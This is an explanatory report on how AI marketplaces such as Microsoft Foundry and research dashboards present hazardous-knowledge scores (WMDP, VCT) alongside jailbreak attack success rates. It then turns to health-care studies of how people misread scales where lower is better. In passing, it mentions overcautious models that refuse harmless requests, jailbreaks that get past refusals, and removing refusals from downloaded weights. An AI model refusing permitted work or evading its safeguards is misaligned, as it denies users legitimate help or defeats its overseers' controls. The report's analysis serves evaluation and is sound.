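# Showing hazardous-knowledge scores to customers who are choosing an AI model

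## What does a hazardous-knowledge score measure?

Companies that offer access to many AI models publish comparison tables to help customers choose. Each row lists a model's price, speed and, usually, a quality index, which averages its scores on tests of general ability. Some tables also include a hazardous-knowledge score, which is the model's accuracy on test questions whose answers could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Customers look for a high quality index, but a higher hazardous-knowledge score indicates more knowledge that could be used to cause harm.

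### The test behind the number

The best-known source of such scores is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that Microsoft, among others, uses in its model catalogue. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. AI developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, but they kept the tests private, and each test covered only a few scenarios. This left outside researchers unable to measure the hazard or work on reducing it. So a consortium of academics and technical consultants, including people from the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit research group), the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, spent more than $200,000 on a test that anyone could run. They also wanted a target for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model.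 They published one such method with the questions, but they did not aim to help customers choose a model.

The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Another version of the paper has 4,157, so it helps to check which set a published score comes from. Every question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. A score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore indicates almost no knowledge of the material tested, even though it looks like almost a third of the way up.

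To write the questions, the specialists first outlined how an attacker would proceed, from the first idea to the finished weapon or intrusion, and then asked what that person would need to know along the way. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of biological weapons and how virologists alter and measure viruses. Many of the cybersecurity questions give the model code or recorded network traffic to interpret. Some of the material is fairly ordinary, and 130 of the 412 chemistry questions in the longer version are labeled "general knowledge".

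The test's builders deliberately left out the most dangerous material. They immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as too sensitive to publish. Two further experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The remaining questions cover what Li and colleagues describe as precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge they actually worry about. The test is called a "proxy" because it measures something that should rise and fall with the dangerous knowledge, without containing that knowledge.

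There is some evidence that scores on the public questions are a proxy for more sensitive knowledge. The benchmark's builders removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then privately tested two open models of the time, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on them. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. The check was sensible but small, and it covered only biology. Even a perfect proxy for knowledge would not fully show how much a model could help an attacker. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

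### One number from three tests

Inspect Evals, a public library from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a ready-made version of *WMDP* that runs biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as three separate tests. A publisher with room for only one column has to combine the three scores, and the result depends on how they are combined.

Suppose a model answers 0.85 of the biology questions correctly, 0.75 of the chemistry questions and 0.60 of the cybersecurity questions. The plain mean treats the three subjects alike:

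(0.85 + 0.75 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.733

The question-weighted mean treats every question alike:

(1,273 × 0.85 + 408 × 0.75 + 1,987 × 0.60) / 3,668 = 0.703

The second figure is lower because cybersecurity, the model's weakest subject, supplies 54% of the questions, and chemistry only 11%. A difference of three hundredths is enough to change how models rank. Another model that scores 0.72 in all three subjects has a mean of 0.72 by either method, so it looks less hazardous than the first model under the plain mean and more hazardous under the weighted one.

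SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives separate WMDP results for Grok 4.6 and its predecessor, and these show what else an average can hide. The two means below are calculated from those results and the 3,668-question set.

| | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Chemistry | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Plain mean | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Question-weighted mean | 86.3% | 89.5% |

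The newer model's combined score is higher by about one point or about three, depending on the method, but the whole rise comes from cybersecurity. The model scored slightly lower in biology and chemistry. A customer worried about biological weapons would draw the wrong conclusion from the combined score alone.

### How much room is left at the top

Those results also show that WMDP scores have little room left to rise. When the test was new, Yi-34B, then among the strongest open models, scored 76.3% in biology and 45.8% in cybersecurity. Grok 4.6 scores about 90% in both. Researchers call a test saturated when most strong models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis from around the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, already judged WMDP largely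 saturated. It also thought that many of the test's questions were more like a science quiz than anything a person would face in a laboratory.

Small differences between scores near the ceiling don't mean much. The 0.9-point fall in biology between the two Grok models amounts to about eleven questions out of 1,273, which chance could easily produce. The cybersecurity gain, at nearly 140 questions, is harder to attribute to chance. Scores will still vary widely in a marketplace that lists small, cheap models beside the strongest ones, but the difference a customer sees between two leading models may be due to chance.

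The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is harder. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to test whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, often from a photograph as well as a description. The questions draw on practical knowledge that virologists gain in the lab and that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Epoch AI considered the VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP.

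The scoring is part of what makes the test difficult. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. A score of 60% on this test is therefore a very different achievement from 60% on WMDP, and a table that put the two side by side without explanation would mislead readers.

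In 2026, SpaceXAI reported both VCT and WMDP scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes VCT but not WMDP among its biological tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares thirteen models with publicly downloadable weights, using only the 107 VCT questions that need no images.

| Who took the test | Version | Score | Source |
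|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | with images | 67.4% | SpaceXAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | with images | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | with images | 55% | Anthropic |
| Expert virologists | with images | 22.1% | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | text only | 56.4% | Reflection AI |
| Beam | text only | 52% | Reflection AI |
| Kimi K3 | text only | 50.5% | Reflection AI |
| Expert virologists | text only | 21.1% | Reflection AI |

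Every model in the table scores more than twice as high as the experts, but the best models still miss about a third of the questions, so the test can still register improvement. Small differences between scores are unreliable here too. When Anthropic updated its VCT software, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful.

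### What a model knows and what it will do

WMDP and VCT both test a model's knowledge. A customer could easily mistake the result for a measure of whether the model refuses harmful requests, how well its safeguards hold up under attack, or how much it would help a real attacker. The score can be a poor guide to any of these.

A hazardous-knowledge score doesn't measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Besides VCT, Reflection AI gave the thirteen models it tested 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of them. GLM-5.2, which led the text-only VCT ranking, was one of ten models that refused 35.9% or fewer. A customer who saw only the virology scores would see that the two models were about four points apart, but not that their refusal rates differed by at least 28.7 points.

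Refusals can also lower a knowledge score, because a model that declines to answer a test question gets no credit for knowing the answer. Anthropic found that several of its biological tests were prone to this, so it took some of the scores from an earlier version of the model with the harmlessness safeguards removed. SpaceXAI likewise ran its WMDP and VCT tests without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A marketplace that tests models through their public interfaces cannot remove the safeguards, so some of its low hazard scores may come from models that know the answers but refuse to give them.

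Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving out knowledge it has. Testers usually measure their strength by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Here too, lower is better. Testers often include jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's refusals. Grok 4.6, which scored 90% on WMDP's biology questions, complied with 0.04% of requests in SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks and 3.9% in a public set called StrongREJECT. Its predecessor did worse on the first set (0.73%) but better on the second (1.5%), so the rate depends on which attacks the tester tries.

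One model can also come with more than one set of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with extra protections in biology and cybersecurity, and gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A test of the underlying knowledge would give both products the same score. Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 used to hand many biology questions to a less capable model, and that an update cut those handovers by about 85%. Customers could then get more biology help from a product listed in the table under the same name.

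People care most about how much a model would help a real attacker, which is also the hardest of these to measure. Reflection AI tried to measure it with twenty volunteers who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. An expert then graded the plans on paper. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero, although both models beat expert virologists on VCT by a wide margin. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because one high scorer in ten might be a fluke or might be the kind of person to worry about. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its own stronger model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone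 with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge cannot measure the manual skill that comes from doing experiments, or the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. Epoch AI concluded that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very ambiguous.

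Suppose a model called Larch scores 0.88 on WMDP, and its vendor sells it only through an online service. Testers send it 1,000 harmful requests in various disguises. Larch answers 15 of them, and a separate filter blocks 12 of those answers before they reach the user, so the attack success rate is 0.3%. Anyone who receives one of the other three answers still needs materials, equipment and practice to cause harm. Larch is well guarded, but it still appears near the hazardous end of the column because the column shows only its WMDP score. That score would stay at 0.88 even if the vendor released Larch's weights for download, which would let anyone run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing.

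## Where do customers see these scores today?

Microsoft Foundry is the clearest example of a marketplace that shows hazardous-knowledge scores to people choosing a model. Microsoft's cloud customers use it to compare and run AI models from many developers and to build products with them. Research groups and security companies also publish scores for dangerous abilities, but they handle knowledge and safeguards differently.

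### The leaderboards in Microsoft Foundry

Until mid-2025, Foundry ranked models on quality, cost and throughput (how fast a model produces text). Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of Responsible AI, then told the Financial Times that a safety ranking would let people "directly shop and understand" what the models can do, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. Verdict reported that thousands of customers already had access to the leaderboard.

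Microsoft opened the safety leaderboards on 20 June 2025, and they are still in public preview. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) presented them as a tool for developers, compliance teams and people responsible for AI governance, especially useful in fields such as healthcare, education and finance. Customers got a main safety ranking, a chart of quality against safety, and five smaller leaderboards for particular concerns.

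The main ranking uses HarmBench rather than WMDP. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests in seven categories, ranging from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft sends the requests to each model and calculates the attack success rate. WMDP scores appear on a separate leaderboard, "Knowledge in sensitive domains", which shows each model's average accuracy across biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. This description suggests that the three subjects count equally, regardless of how many questions each has.

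Microsoft summarises the five smaller leaderboards in its documentation and explains how to read each score. Some of the tests ran with Foundry's guardrails (filters that block harmful content) turned on.

| Leaderboard | Test | Which direction is better, according to the summary | Guardrails during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful behavior | HarmBench | Lower | Off |
| Contextually harmful behavior | HarmBench | Lower | Off |
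| Copyright violations | HarmBench | Lower | Off |
| Toxicity detection | ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech | Higher | Off |
| Knowledge in sensitive domains | WMDP | Not stated | On |

The note for WMDP reads, "Higher accuracy indicates more knowledge of sensitive capabilities." A reader who knows what the test is for will understand this as a warning, but someone who has just read that higher is better for reasoning, coding and mathematics could easily take it as praise.

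Microsoft does explain, where it describes the test on the same page, that a higher score means more knowledge of dangerous capabilities, which it calls "worse behavior from a safety standpoint". But the page is long and technical, and its short guide to interpreting the leaderboards covers the quality index, attack success rates, speed and cost without mentioning WMDP. Microsoft's training unit *Select models using benchmarks* is a little clearer than the summary because it describes the knowledge as "potentially dangerous", but learners still have to work out that a low score is better.

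### Is a higher safety score better or worse?

Microsoft's instructions for using the leaderboards include this tip for customers: "A higher score indicates better performance for quality and safety metrics." But the main safety ranking uses the attack success rate, and on the methodology page a lower rate counts as safer.

Both statements can be true if Foundry subtracts the attack success rate from 1 before displaying it. A model that complies with 8% of harmful requests would then get a safety score of 0.92, so a higher number would be better. Two details in the instructions fit this explanation. Microsoft calls the scores "normalized indexes", and it tells customers that models near the top-right corner of the trade-off chart do well on both axes. If the chart used the raw attack success rate, that corner would hold capable models that comply with harmful requests most often.

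A flipped score is the most likely explanation, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't confirm it or give a formula for one. Microsoft gives the same advice about the top-right corner for the chart of quality against cost, where a cheaper model is better, so either Foundry reverses the cost axis too or Microsoft wrote the advice loosely. At launch, Liu described the safety side of the chart as an attack success rate, with lower values better. The advice may have been added later, since an earlier version of the instructions, Microsoft's *Compare and select models using the model leaderboard in Azure AI Foundry*, had neither the advice nor a chart for safety.

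The tip would still be wrong for WMDP if the attack success rate were flipped. According to the methodology page, the WMDP leaderboard shows accuracy, so a model that answers 88% of the questions correctly should score 0.88. If a customer counts WMDP among the "safety metrics", as Microsoft's documentation does, the tip makes 0.88 look safer than 0.40. The instructions also suggest reviewing a "ranked list" for each scenario but don't specify whether the WMDP list starts with the highest score or the lowest.

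### What the tests measure under these conditions

Microsoft measures the "attack success rate" on Foundry by sending models HarmBench's requests as they are, with no jailbreaks. A model that places well in Foundry's main ranking therefore usually refuses plain requests for something harmful, but it may not hold out against a determined attacker. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* describes a similar procedure on a Stanford leaderboard, and notes that the original test applied 16 attack methods to each request. It also marks HarmBench as saturated.

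A model could also get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. Scale Labs warns that stronger safeguards can lead models to refuse harmless requests, and that safety tests rarely check for this. Foundry's chart of quality against safety would reveal an extreme case, because a model that refused every question would score badly on quality. It might not reveal a model that was overcautious only about medicine or chemistry. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each answer could do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review, found that 79% of 210 safety tests likewise scored safety as pass or fail, without measuring severity.

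The guardrail settings are also confusing, because Microsoft turns guardrails off for HarmBench but leaves the default ones on for WMDP. The default guardrails cover violence, self-harm, sexual content, hate and unfairness. They do not target biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so they should have little effect on WMDP scores, although a filter that blocked a question by mistake would lower the score, as a refusal does.

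Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) argues that the uneven settings make the results impossible to compare. Enkrypt AI sells a competing service, so it has an interest in finding faults. Its objection is fairly weak for rankings within a single leaderboard, where every model is tested under the same conditions, but stronger for a customer who wants to know how the finished product will behave. For Larch, the invented model from the previous section, a test with the filter off would give an attack success rate of 1.5%, five times the 0.3% that applies to its users.

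Chemistry knowledge also counts on two leaderboards. Foundry's quality index averages up to eight tests, including ChemBench, a chemistry test. If all eight count equally, a model that gains 16 percentage points on ChemBench gains two points on the index. Some of the same learning could also raise its WMDP score. These results are consistent, because chemistry is useful both to a pharmaceutical company and to someone trying to make a weapon. But a customer could see a model credited for its chemistry on one leaderboard and marked as more hazardous for it on another, with no explanation of how the two are related.

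### How a customer gets to the WMDP score

Foundry's main leaderboard table doesn't include WMDP scores, so a customer can go through most of the selection process without seeing them. The front page of the model catalogue shows a snapshot of the leaderboard, and the full table has sortable columns for quality, safety, estimated cost and throughput. The safety ranking uses HarmBench. Microsoft tells customers who want the WMDP leaderboard to scroll down to a section called "Leaderboards by scenario" and choose a category.

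Microsoft points customers mainly toward measures other than hazardous-knowledge scores. According to Microsoft's *Compare models using the model leaderboard (preview) (classic)*, which covers the older version of the platform, quality is the most common criterion for choosing a model, followed by safety, cost and performance. In a practice exercise, Microsoft's *Explore and compare models*, learners view the top models for all four criteria, note which score highest on quality, then compare three versions of GPT-4.1 on cost and throughput. The training module on model selection is for intermediate-level data scientists and AI engineers. Many will know what an accuracy score is, but few are likely to know what WMDP was built to measure.

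Customers can also ask an AI assistant connected to Foundry whether they should switch models. Microsoft says the tool behind these recommendations weighs quality against cost, and does not mention safety. Another feature lets customers run tests on their own models. The examples Microsoft lists include ChemBench, a chemistry test, but not WMDP or HarmBench. A company that had trained a model further on its own data could use a test from that list to check whether the model had improved at chemistry, but would have to look elsewhere for a test of hazardous knowledge.

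The public page for a single model can be even less informative. Microsoft's *OpenAI gpt-5.1* (2025) gives a quality index of 0.90 and no WMDP score. Its safety section quotes OpenAI's jailbreak tests of two older models instead of GPT-5.1. GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 and o1-preview scored 84. Higher is better on that scale, so a customer who went from this page to the methodology page would have to read the scores the opposite way.

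Some models may have no safety results. Microsoft gives priority on the leaderboards to models that it sells directly, and its instructions state that benchmark results are available for only some of the catalogue. In a separate document about safety evaluations, Microsoft states that it has not evaluated Anthropic's models or open models from other suppliers against its Responsible AI standards. These models could still have leaderboard scores, because running a benchmark is a much narrower exercise, but popular models could be among those without scores. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft Azure*, an independent comparison of the 74 models on Microsoft's cloud, ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first for intelligence with a score of 59, GPT-6 Astra second with 57 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 third with 55. A customer who finds no WMDP score for a model should treat its hazardous knowledge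 as unknown, not low.

Artificial Analysis compares AI models on intelligence, time and price. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* points out that Artificial Analysis builds its indices from capability tests and includes no security component. Customers who choose a model from a comparison like this won't see a hazard score.

### Risk ratings from security companies

Several security companies now rate AI models for business customers. Most focus more on how easily an attacker can make a model misbehave than on what the model knows. Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026) introduced a score from 0 to 1,000 that combines the attack success rate with the damage a successful attack could do. Its categories include data theft and insecure code. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* measure resistance to jailbreaks and to longer attacks on AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance,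 an industry association, grades models from A to F, with separate grades for areas such as privacy and reliability.

Enkrypt AI comes closer to the subject of WMDP, because its tests include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It measures the share of attacks that succeed in each area and averages the results into a risk score, for which lower is better. It then flips that score into a rating from 5 for safe to 0 for risky. The three reference points in Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* fit a simple formula:

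rating = 5 − (risk score / 12.5)

A risk score of 25 gives a rating of 3, and a score of 62.5 gives a rating of 0. Enkrypt AI's customers can look up how this conversion turns a higher risk score into a lower rating, while Foundry's customers can't look up how its scores are reversed. Enkrypt AI's risk score also appears in at least one product where people choose models. The company reports that Kilo Code, a coding tool, shows the score on its model cards beside the completion rate and the cost per attempt. This places it closer to the price than the WMDP score is on Foundry, but it measures successful attacks, not hazardous knowledge.

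WMDP scores also appear on general benchmark sites. On LLM Stats, for example, Grok-4.1 Thinking is shown as the leader with a score of 0.840, but it is the only model listed.

### Dashboards from research groups

Three research organisations publish dashboards that deal with dangerous knowledge more directly. The dashboards are mainly for people who follow AI risk, but customers can consult them too. Each organisation has made a different choice about whether to combine knowledge and safeguards in its scores.

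The Center for AI Safety, which helped build WMDP, launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025. It ranks models on separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. The risk leaderboard uses a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The index averages six tests, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. One uses questions from the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how useful a model is for answering biology questions that could also help someone make a weapon. The other five cover jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, strategic deception and harmful actions in text adventure games.

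Virology is only one of six tests in the average, so two models that differed by 60 points on virology but matched on the other five would have indices only 10 points apart. A good score for honesty about uncertainty could also offset a bad score for dangerous biology answers. That may be reasonable for a general measure of bad behaviour, but it makes the index a poor guide for a customer worried about biological weapons.

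At launch, the separate risk and capability rankings differed clearly. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability leaderboards and ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest Risk Index, at 33.6. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures are now useful only for illustrating the design.

SecureBio opened its own dashboard in June 2026. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies, with over a dozen measures. SecureBio combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. A higher number means a model is more capable in biology. SecureBio measures safeguards separately, with tests such as BioTIER, so good safeguards don't lower a model's score on the index.

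This avoids confusing what a model knows with what it will do. Someone who looked only at the Bio Capabilities Index could still take a high score as a recommendation, and it might be a fair one for a biologist looking for a research assistant. SecureBio runs all the models under identical test settings, so its comparisons are more reliable than a table compiled from developers' own reports.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control over AI. For each kind of risk, Concordia AI gives models a capability score (higher means more capable) and a safety score (higher means safer), then combines them into a risk index (lower is better). WMDP's cybersecurity and chemistry questions count toward capability, while tests of refusals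 and resistance to jailbreaks count toward safety.

In the third quarter of 2025, the platform's top score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 88.0, up from 68.9 a year earlier. The highest risk index had risen by 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Yet the GPT and Claude families had low risk indices throughout, even though they included some of the most capable models. Larch would look better under the same method, because its strong safeguards would offset some of its 0.88 on WMDP. However, a middling index could belong to a model with a lot of hazardous knowledge and good safeguards, or to one with little such knowledge and hardly any safeguards. Those two models would pose very different dangers if someone bypassed the safeguards, so a customer would need the separate scores as well.

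| Display | What it measures | Which direction is good | What stands next to it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, main safety ranking | Compliance with plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | Lower attack success rate; the displayed score may be flipped | Quality, cost and throughput | Developers, compliance teams and AI governance staff |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Knowledge in sensitive domains" | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Lower | Leaderboards for other scenarios, such as coding and reasoning | The same customers |
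| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Virology answers averaged with five tests of behaviour | Lower | Separate rankings for text and vision | People who follow AI safety, including non-specialists |
| SecureBio, Bio Capabilities Index | Ability in biology | Higher means more capable, not safer | Separate results for safeguards | People who track biological risk |
| Concordia AI, risk index | Dangerous capability combined with safeguards | Lower | Separate capability and safety scores | Policymakers, researchers and developers |

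## How well do people read a score when lower is better?

Lower is better for a hazardous-knowledge score, but it appears among scores for which higher is better. Microsoft doesn't state the direction in its note on its WMDP leaderboard, so customers have to work it out. Publishers of health-care ratings have faced the same problem for more than twenty years, because many of their measures count deaths, infections and other bad outcomes. Several research teams have tested how well people read such measures. None tested people choosing an AI model, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI customers.

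### Nursing-home ratings

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, began publishing quality measures for nursing homes in 2002. Gerteis, Gerteis and colleagues interviewed 90 people aged 45 to 75, just over half of them college graduates, to find out whether people understood the measures (*Testing Consumers’ Comprehension of Quality Measures Using Alternative Reporting Formats*, 2007). Each person imagined having an elderly aunt who had had a stroke, and used the measures to decide which nursing homes to visit. All five measures gave the percentage of residents with a problem, such as pressure sores, pain or infections, so a lower percentage was always better.

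Everyone worked through seven displays, each covering ten homes. Three rated the homes with stars, symbols or the words "better", "average" and "worse" instead of percentages. Two were tables of percentages, one of which added a star wherever a home was notably better than the state average. The other two were bar graphs, one modelled on Medicare's website. The percentage tables and bar graphs had a prominent label at the top, "Lower Percentages Mean Better Performance".

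Interviewers asked two questions about each display. One only required looking something up, such as which home had the highest percentage of residents with pressure sores. The other required a judgement, such as which homes did better than the state average on infections.

| Display | People who read it correctly | Errors in 180 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Table of words | 89% | 12 |
| Table of stars | 86% | 14 |
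| Table of three symbols | 76% | 22 |
| Table of percentages | 76% | 24 |
| Table of percentages with stars | 73% | 25 |
| Bar graph with the state average as a line | 72% | 31 |
| Standard bar graph | 47% | 54 |

The direction of the scale can't fully explain why 89% of people read the table of words correctly but only 47% read the standard bar graph correctly. The other bar graph had the same direction and the same label, and 72% of people read it correctly. It differed mainly in showing the state average as a line across the bars instead of as an extra bar. Lower was also better in the plain table of percentages, and people read it as well as they read the table of symbols. Because the bar graphs spread the five measures over five pages, people also sometimes looked at the wrong one.

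Gerteis and colleagues put almost a fifth of all errors down to the direction of the scale. People made 182 errors in total, so that is about 35. These must have come from the four displays with percentages or bars, because a reader can't get the direction of the word "worse" backwards. Only the judgement question depended on direction, and 90 people answered it once for each of the four displays:

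35 / (90 × 4) ≈ 0.10

So roughly one judgement in ten was wrong because the reader had the scale backwards. The figure is approximate because interviewers inferred the cause of each error from what people said. But it is high for a task with a clear label and only ten homes to compare.

People's explanations show that they went wrong in different ways. Several read and understood the label but forgot it when answering the questions. Some said it was hard to think of lower numbers as better because this was unfamiliar and counterintuitive. People often didn't realise they were reading the data backwards, and some said the display was easy to use.

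Others thought a home with many residents with pressure sores must be especially good at treating them, and so attracted more people who had them. The idea has some basis, since a good cancer hospital does have many cancer patients, but this measure was meant to identify homes that had failed to prevent the sores. The interviewers couldn't tell whether people started with the theory and therefore liked high numbers, or assumed high numbers were good and then came up with a theory to fit.

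Gerteis and colleagues didn't test a version in which higher percentages were better, such as the percentage of residents without pressure sores. They could count the people who said the direction confused them, but they couldn't measure how much better everyone would have done with the scale reversed.

### German hospital report cards

A much larger study seems to show that simply telling people whether higher or lower is better helps a lot. Sander, Emmert and colleagues (2015), in *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards*, surveyed 2,027 people in Germany. They copied how ten of the country's most visited hospital comparison websites presented death rates for a common heart procedure, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Each person saw three of these report cards, chosen at random, and tried to pick the best of the five hospitals on each.

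On average, about 61% of people found the hospital with the lowest mortality, about 7% picked the one with the highest, and 15% said they couldn't answer. A third of people got all three cards right. The success rate was 68.9% on the five cards that stated whether high or low values were better, and 52.7% on the five that didn't.

The label may not account for the whole difference of 16 percentage points. People saw cards at random, so the two groups of readers should have been much alike. But the cards came from real websites, and those that stated the direction also differed from the rest in layout, symbols and completeness.

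| Card | Direction stated | Format | Missing data | Chose lowest mortality | Chose highest mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Bars with traffic lights | No | 77% | 3% |
| D | Yes | Bars with traffic lights | No | 77% | 2% |
| H | Yes | Bars with traffic lights | No | 68% | 1% |
| G | Yes | Bars without symbols | No | 65% | 9% |
| I | Yes | Table with symbols | No | 58% | 11% |
| F | No | Bars with thumbs up or down | Yes | 73% | 1% |
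| K | No | Table with symbols | Yes | 66% | 14% |
| E | No | Table without symbols | No | 65% | 10% |
| B | No | Table with symbols | Yes | 31% | 4% |
| C | No | Table without symbols | Yes | 27% | 13% |

Cards B and C, which both had missing data, lower the average for the unlabelled group. On card B, the hospital with the lowest mortality was one of two with missing figures, and some people said they had rejected it for that reason. More than a third of those who saw card C couldn't answer. Without these two cards, the unlabelled group averages about 68%, almost the same as the labelled group.

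The last column of the table is a better guide to direction errors, because someone who reads the scale backwards should pick the hospital with the highest mortality, though some people will also have picked it by guessing. On average, 5% of people chose this hospital on the labelled cards and 8% on the unlabelled ones. But other features of the cards could again explain the difference. On the four cards that combined bars with traffic lights or thumbs, only about 2% chose the worst hospital, and one of those cards didn't state the direction. Around one person in ten chose the worst hospital on cards G and I, even though both stated the direction.

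The labels may still have helped. To find out, a researcher would have to show the same card to two randomly assigned groups, but explain on only one group's version whether lower or higher scores are better. Sander and colleagues studied existing websites without changing them, and they call their recommendations preliminary.

The study is more useful as a measure of how often people struggle with a metric where lower is better, even when it ought to be easy. A high hospital death rate is obviously bad, and the sample was better educated than German internet users in general. Yet one person who was puzzled by a chart asked, "is a lot of blue good?", and 67 of the written explanations gave a higher value as the reason for choosing a hospital.

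### An experiment that reversed the scale

The most direct evidence comes from Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007), in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, who gave people the same kind of information in both directions. One version described hospital staffing as the number of patients per nurse, so a lower number was better. The other used the number of nurses per 100 patients, so a higher number was better. The two are easy to convert:

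nurses per 100 patients = 100 / patients per nurse

A hospital with four patients per nurse has 25 nurses per 100 patients, and a hospital with five patients per nurse has 20. The first hospital is better staffed, but its number is smaller when staffing is reported as patients per nurse and larger when it is reported as nurses per 100 patients.

A conference summary by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) describes three experiments on hospital choice, which involved 303 working-age adults with a range of education. In one of them, people understood the information better and chose better hospitals when higher numbers meant better. The benefit was larger for people with low numeracy, meaning those who have trouble understanding and using numbers, presumably because more numerate people found it easier to reverse the scale in their heads.

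The experiment comes closer than the German survey to isolating the effect of direction, but its two versions also differed in the size of the gaps between hospitals. Going from four patients per nurse to five means losing five nurses per 100 patients, while going from nine to ten means losing only about one. Some differences between hospitals may therefore have been easier to see in one version than in the other.

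The result also needs more replication. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* (McCaffery, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, 2013), a review of ways to make health information easier to understand, lists "higher number is better" among the features that helped people with low health literacy, using the example of nurses and patients, but cites only one study for it. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a series that condenses systematic reviews, rated the certainty of the evidence for this and other single changes as very low. That rating reflects the amount and quality of the research and doesn't mean that the effect is small. The nursing-home interviews also support this finding, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that inverted scales cause mistakes, though how many is much less certain.

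### Why people get the direction wrong

The simplest explanation is that people have learned to treat bigger numbers as better, as they are in school marks, star ratings and most test scores. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins (2014), in *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*, describe this as an expectation that readers bring with them, and count inverted scales among the things that make information harder to process. Readers have to notice that the scale is inverted, then reverse the usual rule for every comparison.

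The same review distinguishes slow, deliberate thinking, which people need for calculations, from fast thinking, which relies on feelings about what is good or bad. People use fast thinking more when they are short of time or have too much to take in. This would explain how someone can know that lower is better and still choose the larger number. Readers would correct the mistake if they stopped to think, but nothing about the number prompts them to.

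Mixing measures where higher is better with measures where lower is better should make this worse. In the nursing-home study, every measure ran in the same direction, so people only had to adjust once, and some still failed to. A customer who looks at quality, cost, throughput and then WMDP on Microsoft Foundry has to change direction three times. In *Best Practices in Public Reporting No. 1*, a guide for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Hibbard and Sofaer warn that readers are more likely to be confused when a high number is good on one measure and bad on another. They don't cite an experiment for this, but it is consistent with the nursing-home study, where some people were confused even though the directions weren't mixed.

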